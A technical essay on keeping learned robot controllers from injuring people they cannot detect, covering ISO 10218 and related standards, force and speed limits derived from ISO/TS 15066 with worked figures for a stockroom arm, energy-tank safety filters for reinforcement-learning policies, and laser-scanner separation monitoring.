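# Keeping learned robot controllers from harming people they cannot reliably detect

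## The problem, the robot and the safety standards

Robots in factories, warehouses and public buildings increasingly run on trained controllers instead of hand-written ones. The safety rules for these robots are written in terms of harm to people, but many robots cannot tell from their sensor readings whether a person is present. Engineers therefore replace the rules with limits that only partly match them but that a robot can check, such as a maximum contact force or a minimum distance to anything nearby.

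A robot cannot directly sense whether it is obeying the rule "do not injure a person". An injury is a change in somebody's body, such as a bruise or a broken wrist, and the robot has no sensor for it. At best, software can estimate from motor currents and joint torques how hard the arm is pressing on something. Software must also infer whether a person is there, because cameras and scanners return only colours and distances. Both problems are harder because the robot has to act before an injury happens. By the time anyone can confirm one, the robot has already broken the rule.

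### What a learned policy receives

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that somebody trained on data or in simulation and that maps sensor readings to robot motions. The data may be recordings of people steering the robot through a task. In simulation, the network makes a very large number of attempts and a scoring rule reinforces the ones that went well. Once trained, the policy computes

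a = π(o)

many times a second. Here o is the observation, meaning everything the robot's sensors report at that moment, and a is a motion command, for example a target position for each joint. Conventional motor controllers then carry the command out. The observation is different from the true state of the world, usually written s. A worker behind a shelf is part of s whether or not any sensor registers them, and π never receives s.

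A hand-written program may also fail to detect people, but a learned policy adds the problem that nobody specified its motions. An engineer who programs an arm to move between two points can trace its path and put a fence around it. A learned policy chooses the path based on what it observes, and designers generally cannot say in advance where the arm will go when an observation is unfamiliar. They can run tests, but these only sample the arm's behaviour and cannot guarantee its limits.

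Robots can fail to perceive people in several ways, which call for different remedies. Some arms have no outward-looking sensors and measure only joint angles and motor currents, so a person does not affect the controller's observations until the arm touches them.

Other robots have cameras that are too coarse. Policies often work on images about 224 pixels across, because small images need less computation. With a lens that covers 90 degrees, such an image spans 10 metres at a distance of 5 metres. Each pixel then covers about 4.5 centimetres, so a hand is about two pixels wide.

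Shelves, pallets and the robot's own arm block parts of the camera's view, and higher resolution does not reveal what is behind them. Even where the view is clear, the robot depends on a person detector, a component (usually a trained network) that outputs whether people are present and where. Detector errors can cause missed persons and false stops. A missed person means that someone is present but the robot acts as if nobody were. A false stop means that the robot stops, slows or withholds an action although nobody was at risk. Making a given detector more sensitive generally reduces missed persons but increases false stops.

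Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm fetches goods in a stockroom under a learned policy. The arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg and it carries a 2 kg load. A heap of plastic sheeting on the floor is large enough to hide a crouching worker, and the arm's shortest path runs across it. The camera image shows only sheeting whether or not anyone is underneath. There is almost never anyone there, and a robot that never goes near the heap will get little done. But if a worker has crawled under it to look for a dropped part, the same motion could drive the arm into their back.

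### How machine safety is organised

Robot builders work within a safety framework that engineers developed for dangerous machines long before neural networks. Much of it comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The framework begins with a risk assessment. The designer specifies what the machine is for and where it will run, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely each is to injure someone and how bad the injury could be. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment, because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard for robots outside industry, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The general standard, ISO 12100, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health.

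Risk reduction follows an order of preference. The first choice is inherently safe design, which means building the machine so that it cannot do the damage. The designer then adds safeguards, such as fences, scanners and automatic stops, for the risk that remains. Instructions, warnings and training come last. The 2024 draft follows this order for many hazards, with clauses that go from safe design to safeguarding to information for use.

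In the stockroom, safe design might mean a lighter and weaker arm, a safeguard might be a scanner that halts the robot, and the instruction might be a sign telling staff to keep out from under the sheeting. A lighter arm limits the harm even if no sensor detects the worker, whereas the scanner helps only if it detects them and the sign only if they remember it. The order of these measures therefore matters even more than usual for a robot that detects people poorly. The drawback is that an arm too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak for much of the work.

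ISO now sets numerical limits for a "light and weak" robot. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that a robot belongs to Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool can reach no more than 250 mm/s, and it can exert no more than 50 N. The hardware itself must impose these limits. A stronger arm that software holds down to 250 mm/s does not qualify, because the software might fail. Every other industrial robot is Class II. The stockroom arm's mass of 20 kg is enough to put it in Class II. For a manipulator on a moving base, the manufacturer must also state the mass with the base included, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be Class II.

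A Class II robot near people relies on safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is the protective stop, which halts dangerous motion when a protective device such as a light curtain trips. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the current industrial standard requires a robot to have more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. She chaired the ISO working group that wrote the revision.

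Designers give each safety function a performance level from a to e. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines each level as a range of dangerous failures per hour. The right-hand column converts these ranges into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
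| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The performance level a safety function needs depends on the risk it reduces. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer asks whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The worker under the sheeting is rarely exposed, but the injury could be serious and they could hardly escape, since they cannot see the arm coming. That combination requires level d. Frequent exposure would raise it to e.

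The 2025 industrial standard also sets default performance levels. In the extract reproduced in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is d for the protective stop and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The default for the emergency stop is only c, presumably because somebody has to notice the danger and press the button, so it serves as a backup to other measures. The worker under the heap could not press it. A designer may depart from a default only after a fuller, documented risk assessment.

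For the robot's own safety functions, Class I requires at least level b and Class II requires level d. Until 2025, manufacturers had to reach d with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the function, which in practice usually means two channels. Ferraro and colleagues point out that manufacturers may now use a simpler architecture with automatic testing, provided the rate of dangerous failures stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 258 years. They also consider functions that form a chain. If the robot's protective stop has level b and the gripper's has level c, and the designer knows only these levels and not the underlying failure rates, the combined stop earns at most b, the lower of the two.

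Learned policies mostly don't fit these standards. Designers calculate failure rates from component lifetimes, redundancy and the share of faults that self-tests catch, none of which shows whether a neural network will choose a bad motion. The natural arrangement is to leave the policy ungraded, let it propose motions, and have separately graded safety functions override it. Nobody then has to prove the network safe, but safety depends entirely on the override and the sensors that trigger it.

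The grade also doesn't establish whether those sensors can detect the worker. A working scanner pointed at the heap detects only the heap and not the worker. If the arm then hits the worker, no component has failed, and the protective stop keeps its level d. The failure rates in the table don't account for the mistake of relying on a sensor that could not detect the worker. The risk assessment is supposed to catch that mistake.

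### Which standard covers which robot

Industrial robots fall under ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as a partly completed machine. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces, task program and surrounding equipment. The revision incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

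The committee dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. That seems right, since the same arm is more dangerous holding a knife than a foam block. But it is awkward for learned policies. A learned policy takes the place of the task program, which is part of the application, so replacing the policy with a retrained one arguably changes the validated application.

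ISO 10218 covers robots in industrial environments, which are workplaces where public access is restricted or excluded and the people present are working adults. ISO counts warehousing and logistics as industrial, so a staff-only stockroom qualifies. The robot may be mounted on a mobile platform, but the standard excludes the hazards of mobility. It therefore covers the stockroom robot's arm but not its driving, and a different document applies if the robot drives into the heap.

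ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. The United States has its own series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, whose third and last part covers the duties of companies that use them (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, September 2026). ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance to stay upright.

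Such standards are voluntary, but they have legal effect in Europe. According to IBF Solutions, the European Commission listed both parts of the new ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Directive safety requirements that the standards cover.

If customers can enter the stockroom, the robot falls under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, instead of ISO 10218. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Its successor, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026, and no announcement of its publication had surfaced by early December. An earlier draft, from 2024, covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and commercial service. It excludes medical robots, toys, flying robots and robots that travel faster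 than 20 km/h, among others.

Service robots also encounter different people than industrial robots do. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early working draft from 2024 of rules common to both kinds, describes service robots as usable with people of any age or ability. A limit derived from working adults may be wrong for a young child, so ISO warns designers who borrow figures from certain industrial standards, including the one on people's approach speeds, to check that they suit elderly people and children.

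Research may not close these gaps soon. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and that much recent work aims to avoid collisions through better perception. Fewer studies address standards, which lag behind the technology.

### Two substitutions

To get from "do not injure a person" to something a robot can check while it moves, engineers make two substitutions.

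The safety standards replace "harm" with a measurable limit, such as a cap on force, pressure or energy at the point of contact. Power and force limiting, for example, allows contact between robot and person while keeping force and pressure below set limits. The robot does not have to identify what it touches, because the same force limit can apply to sheeting and to a worker. ISO's 2024 draft defines contact as "zero distance between robot and an object (including human)".

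The term "person" is replaced by a sensor condition, which is true or false of the observation, such as "the scanner reports an object within two metres that is not on the map". Speed and separation monitoring needs a condition like this to trigger the slowing or stopping that keeps the robot from reaching a person while moving dangerously. ISO 10218 puts the calculation of separation distances in a normative annex, which binds anyone who claims to meet the standard, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance.

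In the stockroom, a force limit lets the arm brush gently against the heap, whatever is in it. A distance rule that treats every unmapped object as a person keeps the arm away from the heap all day, even on the many days when nobody is there. Neither limit is equivalent to the original rule. The specification gap is the difference between what a rule means and what the constraint built to enforce it requires. Because of this gap, the arm can trap a worker under the sheeting without exceeding the permitted force.

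## Harm as a limit on force, pressure and energy

Power and force limiting suits robots that detect people poorly. The designer accepts that the arm will sometimes hit somebody, and restricts its speed, mass and motor force until the impact should be tolerable. The robot needs no person detector, because these limits apply whether or not it detects anyone.

The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since incorporated into ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that ISO kept the values for 29 body regions but now requires the integrator (the company that builds the finished application) to measure contact forces and pressures. The integrator must also tell the user which effective masses, contact areas and limits the application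 relies on.

### Pain, injury and damage to health

The standard definition of harm, physical injury or damage to health, leaves out pain. A firm press on the forearm can hurt without leaving a mark. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers (DGUV), separates the pain threshold from the onset of injury, which means swelling or a minor bruise. Damage to health is broader than injury and includes both fractures and the strain that builds up when a machine repeatedly loads the same joint, even if no single load causes much pain.

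The published limits are based on the onset of pain, partly because researchers can press on a volunteer until it hurts but cannot go on until they injure someone. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the specification, point out that there are hardly any accurate data on mild injury. The available injury data come from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain therefore serves as a lower bound, on the assumption that a pressure too light to hurt is also too light to injure. That seems reasonable for a blunt knock against a healthy adult, and the specification gap is then on the safe side, since the limits forbid some contacts that would hurt but not injure. The assumption is weaker for someone with brittle bones or little feeling in a limb.

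Researchers at the University of Mainz measured these thresholds by pressing a probe slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recording when each person first felt pain. The specification also draws on older recommendations from the German insurers. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), describe most of the specification's limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. They ran new tests on 112 people at 28 body locations. Both accounts could be right if the Mainz study mainly supplied the pressure limits and the older literature the force limits. The speed limit would then rest mainly on unverified data, because engineers calculate it from the force limit.

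Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so the specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, which it calls transient. The undoubled limits apply to quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part or keeps pushing on it. The specification does not double the limits for the skull, forehead and face.

### From a force to a speed

A robot cannot choose the force of a collision it does not expect, but it can choose its speed beforehand. The specification converts one into the other with a simple model, in which two masses collide with a spring between them. The spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness k. One mass is the body part, m_H, and the other is the robot's effective mass, m_R, meaning the mass with which the robot acts at the point of contact. An arm that pivots on a base usually hits with less than its full weight, and the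 specification estimates

m_R = M/2 + m_L

where M is the mass of all moving parts and m_L is the load. The body-part masses are not simply anatomical. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm recoils with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

Let F be the largest force that the body part may bear. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with force kx and stores the energy ½kx². When the force reaches F, the stored energy is

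E = F²/2k

and this is the most that the tissue may absorb.

Now suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because the collision conserves momentum, that shared speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the tissue has absorbed the difference:

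½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ, known as the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k and solving for v gives the speed limit:

v = F/√(μk)

A robot may move faster if it is lighter, or if the body part it might hit has softer tissue or a higher pain threshold. Where pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted force F is the permitted pressure times the contact area, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed.

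The v in this formula is the relative speed of robot and person, so somebody who walks into a stationary arm at an ordinary pace of more than 1 m/s may exceed the limit. Limiting the robot's speed cannot prevent this, but padding helps.

Engineers disagree about how cautious the model is. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call it highly conservative because it treats the collision as fully inelastic, as if robot and person stuck together and the tissue absorbed all the lost energy. Real bodies bounce apart somewhat. Zanella and colleagues reply that the bounce is irrelevant because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound. Their derivation, given above, reaches the same formula without assuming anything about the rebound. I think this settles that complaint, though others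 remain.

Energy predicts pain poorly, although an energy limit may seem simpler than a force limit because it can be set without knowing tissue stiffness. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain, while the ball causes little or none because it spreads the load.

### The stockroom arm

The arm from the stockroom has 20 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg load, so its effective mass is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the body.

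The chest has a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. In a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 N. For a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg, the reduced mass is 12 × 40/52 = 9.23 kg, and the speed limit is 280/√(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s.

For the skull, the force limit is 130 N, the stiffness is 150 N/mm and the mass is 4.4 kg. The reduced mass falls to 3.22 kg, which raises the permitted speed, but the skull is six times as stiff as the chest and the force limit does not double. The permitted speed is therefore 130/√(3.22 × 150,000) = 0.19 m/s, about a third of the speed for the chest.

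These figures assume that the body part can recoil, but a worker lying under the sheeting is against the floor and cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that the designer should then treat the body part as immovable by setting m_H to infinity. The reduced mass becomes the robot's full 12 kg, and the lower, quasi-static force limit applies. The specification lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same body mass, so they think it may underestimate the danger. The table applies both cases to the stockroom arm.

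| Body region | Force limit, impact / clamping | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 280 / 140 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 420 / 210 N | 0.74 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Chest | 280 / 140 N | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 / 130 N | 0.19 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 65 / 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

The permitted speed changes most for the hand, falling to one-ninth when the hand is against a shelf. A hand in free air is light and moves away when struck, but a hand against a shelf must absorb the whole impact.

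The figures for the head are better read as a measure of how bad an accident would be than as permission for a designer to plan contact with it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

A robot that cannot tell which body part it may hit has to use the lowest limit in the table. For the stockroom arm that is the face limit, 0.13 m/s, or 0.07 m/s if the person might be trapped. Crossing a heap one metre wide would take about 8 seconds at the higher of these speeds and 15 at the lower, compared with less than 2 seconds at the chest limit. Even the standard's "reduced speed" of 0.25 m/s is nearly twice the face limit. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated limits of 0.15 m/s for free impact and 0.10 m/s for clamping by the same method. A Panda that could reliably identify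 contact with an arm or torso, rule out clamping and compute its own effective mass could move more than ten times as fast.

Power and force limiting therefore works without a person detector only when the robot moves very slowly. To move faster, the robot must rule out hitting a face, which requires it to recognise body parts. This is harder than recognising people, and no camera can do it through plastic sheeting.

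### Disputes over the limits

#### Two readings of the same specification

ISO/TS 15066 can classify the same contact as both quasi-static and transient. Suppose a robot bumps a hand resting on a table from above, registers the contact and backs off within half a second. The contact is quasi-static under one definition because the hand could not recoil, but transient under another passage because it was brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the consequences of this ambiguity on four commercial robots.

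If engineers class the bump as transient and use the usual 0.6 kg for the hand, the formula permits about 1.3 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test at that speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that their measuring device could take. The limit for the hand is 280 N. Treating the hand as immovable lowered the permitted speed to between 0.3 and 0.4 m/s for most of the robots. Even then, two of the four robots hit with over 100 N more force than predicted near the middle of their workspace. For the back, the model mostly overestimated the force by more than 100 N, which would slow a robot for no benefit.

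They concluded that nobody should use the formula to predict brief clamping forces on the hand. The model omits how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking, both of which affect the real force. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 definitions treat contact as quasi-static when the body part cannot recoil. This appears to favour the stricter reading, but the model still omits both factors.

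The new edition requires measurement, but measurement is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimated that three points and two body parts would take more than five hours. The integrator has to repeat this whenever the application changes. For a fixed program, someone can at least list the places where the arm might trap a hand. There is no such list for a learned policy, so the integrator would have to measure the worst poses the arm can reach, or cap the speed low enough that the pose hardly matters.

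#### How heavy is a moving arm?

The rule of half the moving mass plus the load ignores the arm's pose. An outstretched arm is easy to push sideways and hard to push along its length. A more exact formula computes the effective mass in a given direction u:

1/m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

In this formula, the matrix M describes the arm's inertia in its current pose, and the matrix J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Kirschner and colleagues used the formula to obtain 2.9 kg for the Franka arm, compared with 5.5 kg under the simple rule. Zanella and colleagues found that the simple rule lowers this arm's permitted speed by an average of 43% for contact with the chest and 30% for contact with the face, across many poses and directions.

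The simple rule is not always safe, because in some poses the true effective mass is higher than the rule predicts and the permitted speed is then too high. The exact formula needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, as well as the direction of the impact. If the person's position is unknown, so is the direction, and the calculation must use the worst case. If the robot picks up goods of unknown weight, the load also has to be guessed. Kirschner and colleagues used the exact formula for the Franka arm and still underestimated the force on the hand by more than 100 N in one position.

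Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose reducing the arm's effective mass instead of estimating it better. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as a lighter arm would, which raises the permitted speed. They tested this only in simulation, and it is doubtful that real motors react fast enough to soften the first milliseconds of an impact.

#### Sharp tools

According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asked a safety conference in 2016 whether it is acceptable for a force-limited robot to work among people while handling a knife. The force limits can't be used to decide this, because they are based on blunt contact. According to Kirschner and colleagues, the specification tells designers to avoid sharp contact in all cases.

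ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact limits for machines in general, accounts for contact area by setting a minimum of 0.8 cm² for any evaluation and limiting the mildest class of impacts to 0.18 J/cm². ISO referred the draft back to committee in February 2026.

With a fixed program, the integrator can inspect the tool and round its edges, but when a learned policy picks goods off a shelf, the surface that could touch a person changes with each grasp. If the stockroom robot lifts a box cutter by the wrong end, the arm could stay within every force and speed limit and still cut someone. The remedy is to restrict what the robot may pick up, which again depends on perception, but of objects rather than people.

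#### Adults and children

All 100 volunteers in Mainz were healthy adults. This sample is defensible for the workplaces that ISO 10218 covers, but not for a shop or a home.

Designers cannot get a sensible limit for children by changing only the body mass in the model. If a child's chest counts as 15 kg instead of 40 kg, the reduced mass falls and the stockroom arm's speed limit rises from 0.58 to 0.69 m/s. A sensible limit would also need children's pain thresholds and tissue stiffness, which the specification does not contain. An arm that passes at the height of an adult's chest may also pass at the height of a child's face. The face limit with clamping is the most cautious figure available, but it too comes from adults.

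### Making a learned policy respect the limits

The simplest way to keep a learned policy within these limits is to cap the speed of the motions it commands. Many tasks need more than a speed cap because the robot has to touch an object or a person to complete them. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for one such task, picking a small object, such as a screw, out of a person's open palm.

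The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and chooses the next small movement. It learned in simulation by trial and error, with a score that rewards reaching the hand and penalises jerky motion. Mulkana and colleagues write the score's safety term as two cases, but it reduces to 50 minus the contact force in newtons, so the policy gains points for contacts below 50 N and loses points for harder ones.

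A policy trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding the safety term cut this to 13%. Doubling that term's weight and also encouraging smaller steps near the hand cut it to 0.2%. The finished policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts. Two established methods that treat safety as a separate constraint succeeded in 33% and 56%, with violation rates of 2.4% and 0.2%.

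However, a score cannot rule out any action. Reaching the hand earns a bonus of 500 points, while a 100 N contact loses only 100 points at the final weighting, so a policy that reaches the hand roughly still scores higher than one that is gentle but fails to reach it. Mulkana and colleagues therefore added a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Their filter keeps the gripper's kinetic energy below 0.30 J by scaling down any command that is too fast.

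Mulkana and colleagues then ran 360 handovers with 12 volunteers on a real UR3e arm. Every contact stayed below 10 N, and 95% stayed below 7 N. This is good evidence that the policy is gentle in this task, but weaker evidence that the filter works. They count only 0.93 kg as moving mass, although the whole arm weighs about 11 kg. At 0.93 kg, the filter's 0.30 J cap allows a speed of 0.80 m/s. In the specification's own model, hitting a free hand at that speed would produce a peak force of about 130 N, but the filter is supposed to keep the force below 50 N. The low forces in the trials are probably due more to the policy's slow approach than to the cap.

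The robot also had data on the hand's presence and position. On the real arm, only half of 30 test reaches ended within a centimetre of the target, and the volunteers, who had been told to be cautious, sometimes adjusted their hands to help. A worker under a heap of sheeting would not be taking such care or moving to help the robot.

#### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a software variable that tracks how much more energy a controller may put into the robot. Accelerating the arm lowers this amount, and once it reaches a set minimum, the software scales back any command that would lower it further. The method works with any controller, including a learned policy, because it uses only the commanded forces and the resulting motion.

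Benzi and colleagues used an energy tank to enforce the specification's energy limit directly. They filled it with 5.0 J and set the floor at 3.4 J, which left the arm 1.6 J, the permitted energy for an impact on the chest. When the shoulders became the nearest body part, they lowered the floor to 2.5 J, which left the arm 2.5 J. The method doesn't require a model of the arm's inertia, but it does require identifying the nearest body part.

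Benzi and colleagues compared a speed limit and an energy limit based on different forces. For the chest, their speed limit of 0.29 m/s follows from the 140 N allowed for clamping, while their energy limit of 1.6 J follows from the 280 N allowed for impact. Using 280 N for both would have given a speed limit of 0.58 m/s. This mismatch weakens their claim that the specification's speed limit is too cautious, which they considered proven because the simulated arm often exceeded it while staying within the energy limit. They have better support for a second observation, that a limit on the tool's speed alone would miss the energy in the motion of the other joints. At one point the arm slowed to below the speed limit because that motion had already used up the energy allowance.

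Zhang, Solak and colleagues combined an energy tank with a learned policy in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025). Their robot had to find its way through a maze by touch, with no camera and no people nearby. The policy chose both the movement and the stiffness of the arm, and stiffening the arm while it moved drew energy from the tank. They also limited how fast the energy could flow.

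Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without regard to energy, and it solved the maze in every test when no energy limits were enforced. When they ended any run that exceeded the limits, the policy failed consistently. It succeeded again when a filter scaled its commands to stay within the limits. Policies trained with an energy budget used less energy, although the tightest budgets slowed their learning. Zhang and colleagues left the filter off during training because a filter that silently corrects bad actions keeps the policy from learning that they were bad.

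On a real Franka arm, the three policies trained with energy limits each completed all three of their runs. The policy trained without them failed one of its three runs by pressing too hard at a turn, even though the filter was on and the energy stayed within bounds. Three runs per policy is very few, but the failure makes physical sense, because a tank limits energy and an arm that is barely moving can press hard while using almost none.

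Zanella and colleagues warn that engineers often use energy tanks to prove that a controller is passive, meaning that it cannot generate unlimited energy, and then treat passivity as safety. A tank filled with a very large but finite amount of energy satisfies the proof but doesn't protect people, because the arm can release much of that energy in one blow.

Limiting power as well as energy deals with the sudden blow. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) describes a layer that multiplies the policy's command by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If p is the power that the command would deliver, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the length of a control step, then

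γ ≤ min(P_max/p, E/(p Δt))

The first term holds the power below P_max, and the second stops the command from spending more than the tank contains.

A limit on power still leaves the problem of clamping, because power is force times speed. At a speed of one centimetre per second, a cap of 2 W permits 200 N, which exceeds the force allowed on the chest. A robot that might press a worker against the floor therefore also needs a separate force limit, enforced at the motors, and a way to detect the contact and let go.

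## Treating anything unidentified as a person

A robot can move faster than the contact limits allow as long as nothing is close enough for it to hit. Speed and separation monitoring depends on this, so it needs a sensor to detect when somebody is near. Conventional safety sensors do this without identifying people.

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between a sender and a receiver, and the robot stops when something interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around itself, usually in a horizontal plane, and measures the distance to whatever reflects the light. The designer marks out a zone, and the robot stops when the scanner detects an object inside it.

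Both devices react to anything above a certain size. A forearm and a broom handle of the same thickness trigger them equally, so they can detect that something is within two metres but not whether it is a person. The current edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for scanners, *Electro-sensitive protective equipment – Part 3* (2025), does not cover "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", so a scanner can comply in full without distinguishing a worker from a trolley.

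When a robot treats anything unidentified as a person, most of its errors are unnecessary stops. Someone carrying a large box in front of their face still interrupts the sensor's beam, whereas a trained person detector might not recognise them.

A light curtain stops the robot when expected light fails to arrive, so it treats a black coat or a broken lamp as a person. A scanner instead stops the robot when light reflects back, so an object that reflects too little is treated as empty space. IEC describes an optional remedy, reference boundary monitoring, in which the scanner also checks that a known edge is still at the expected distance. That suits a doorway, but a mobile robot has no fixed edge to check.

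### Cylinders in place of people

IEC defines a scanner's detection capability as its ability to detect specified test pieces. An earlier edition of IEC's standard, *Particular requirements for Active Opto-electronic Protective Devices responsive to Diffuse Reflection* (2008), describes these as cylinders at least 0.3 m long. Their diameter is the smallest object size that the manufacturer promises the scanner will detect, between 30 and 200 mm. The manufacturer supplies them in black, white and a retroreflective material like the strips on a high-visibility vest. The scanner has to detect them both when they are still and when they are moving at up to 1.6 m/s.

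The black cylinder reflects only about 1.8% of the scanner's infrared light. A German occupational safety institute had measured dark materials that people wear, including velvet, corduroy, gumboots and shoe leather, to find a suitable reflectance.

The chance of missing a test piece inside the zone must not exceed 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.4 million. IEC notes that this figure is unrelated to the probability of faults, which the performance level measures. Safety laser scanners must reach performance level d, according to the manufacturer Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR*. Neither the figure nor the performance level gives the chance of missing a person.

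Some safety cameras use a different principle. IEC's *Particular requirements for equipment using vision based protective devices* (2022) covers a camera that looks at a regular pattern, such as a checkerboard on the floor, and reports an object when something hides part of the pattern. The test pieces for these cameras resemble body parts a little more closely:

- A cylinder up to 40 mm across represents a finger, hand or wrist.
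- The arm is a cone that widens from 40 to 55 mm and continues as a cylinder.
- The leg is a cone one metre long that widens from 50 to 117 mm.
- A sphere up to 200 mm across represents the thickness of a whole body.

A device's settings partly determine what it can miss. IM-TEK's *SICK S30B-3011CA*, a reseller's data sheet for a small scanner, lists resolutions from 30 to 150 mm. At 150 mm the scanner should detect a torso, but it is not guaranteed to detect a leg.

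An object's surface also affects detection. IEC warns that a scanner may miss objects darker than the black cylinder, and shiny objects that reflect the beam away like a mirror. Water may have a similar effect. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* describes tests with a matte black plate 200 mm wide, representing the smallest torso that designers of safety sensors consider. The plate reflected about 5% of the light when dry, nearly three times as much as IEC's black cylinder, but the researchers kept it covered in droplets. Some products failed to detect it even when no rain was falling, and the researchers left these out of the main experiment. The scanner standard excludes outdoor use, but people still come in through loading doors wearing wet black raincoats.

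A realistic dummy is not necessarily a harder test than a cylinder. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* describes a test stand for farm robots that began with a dummy carmakers use to test emergency braking, which represents a child aged six or seven. The researchers modified the dummy because its specified clothing and skin reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, which is far from the worst case.

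### How far away the robot must stop

Detecting an object is useful only if the robot has time to stop. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which it must start to react:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains each term and includes a worked example in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop.

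| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can get into the sensed zone before the sensor responds | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
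| S | Separation distance | 1.19 m |

The robot must therefore react to anything that comes within about 1.2 m. More than half of this distance allows for the person's movement, assuming they walk straight at the robot.

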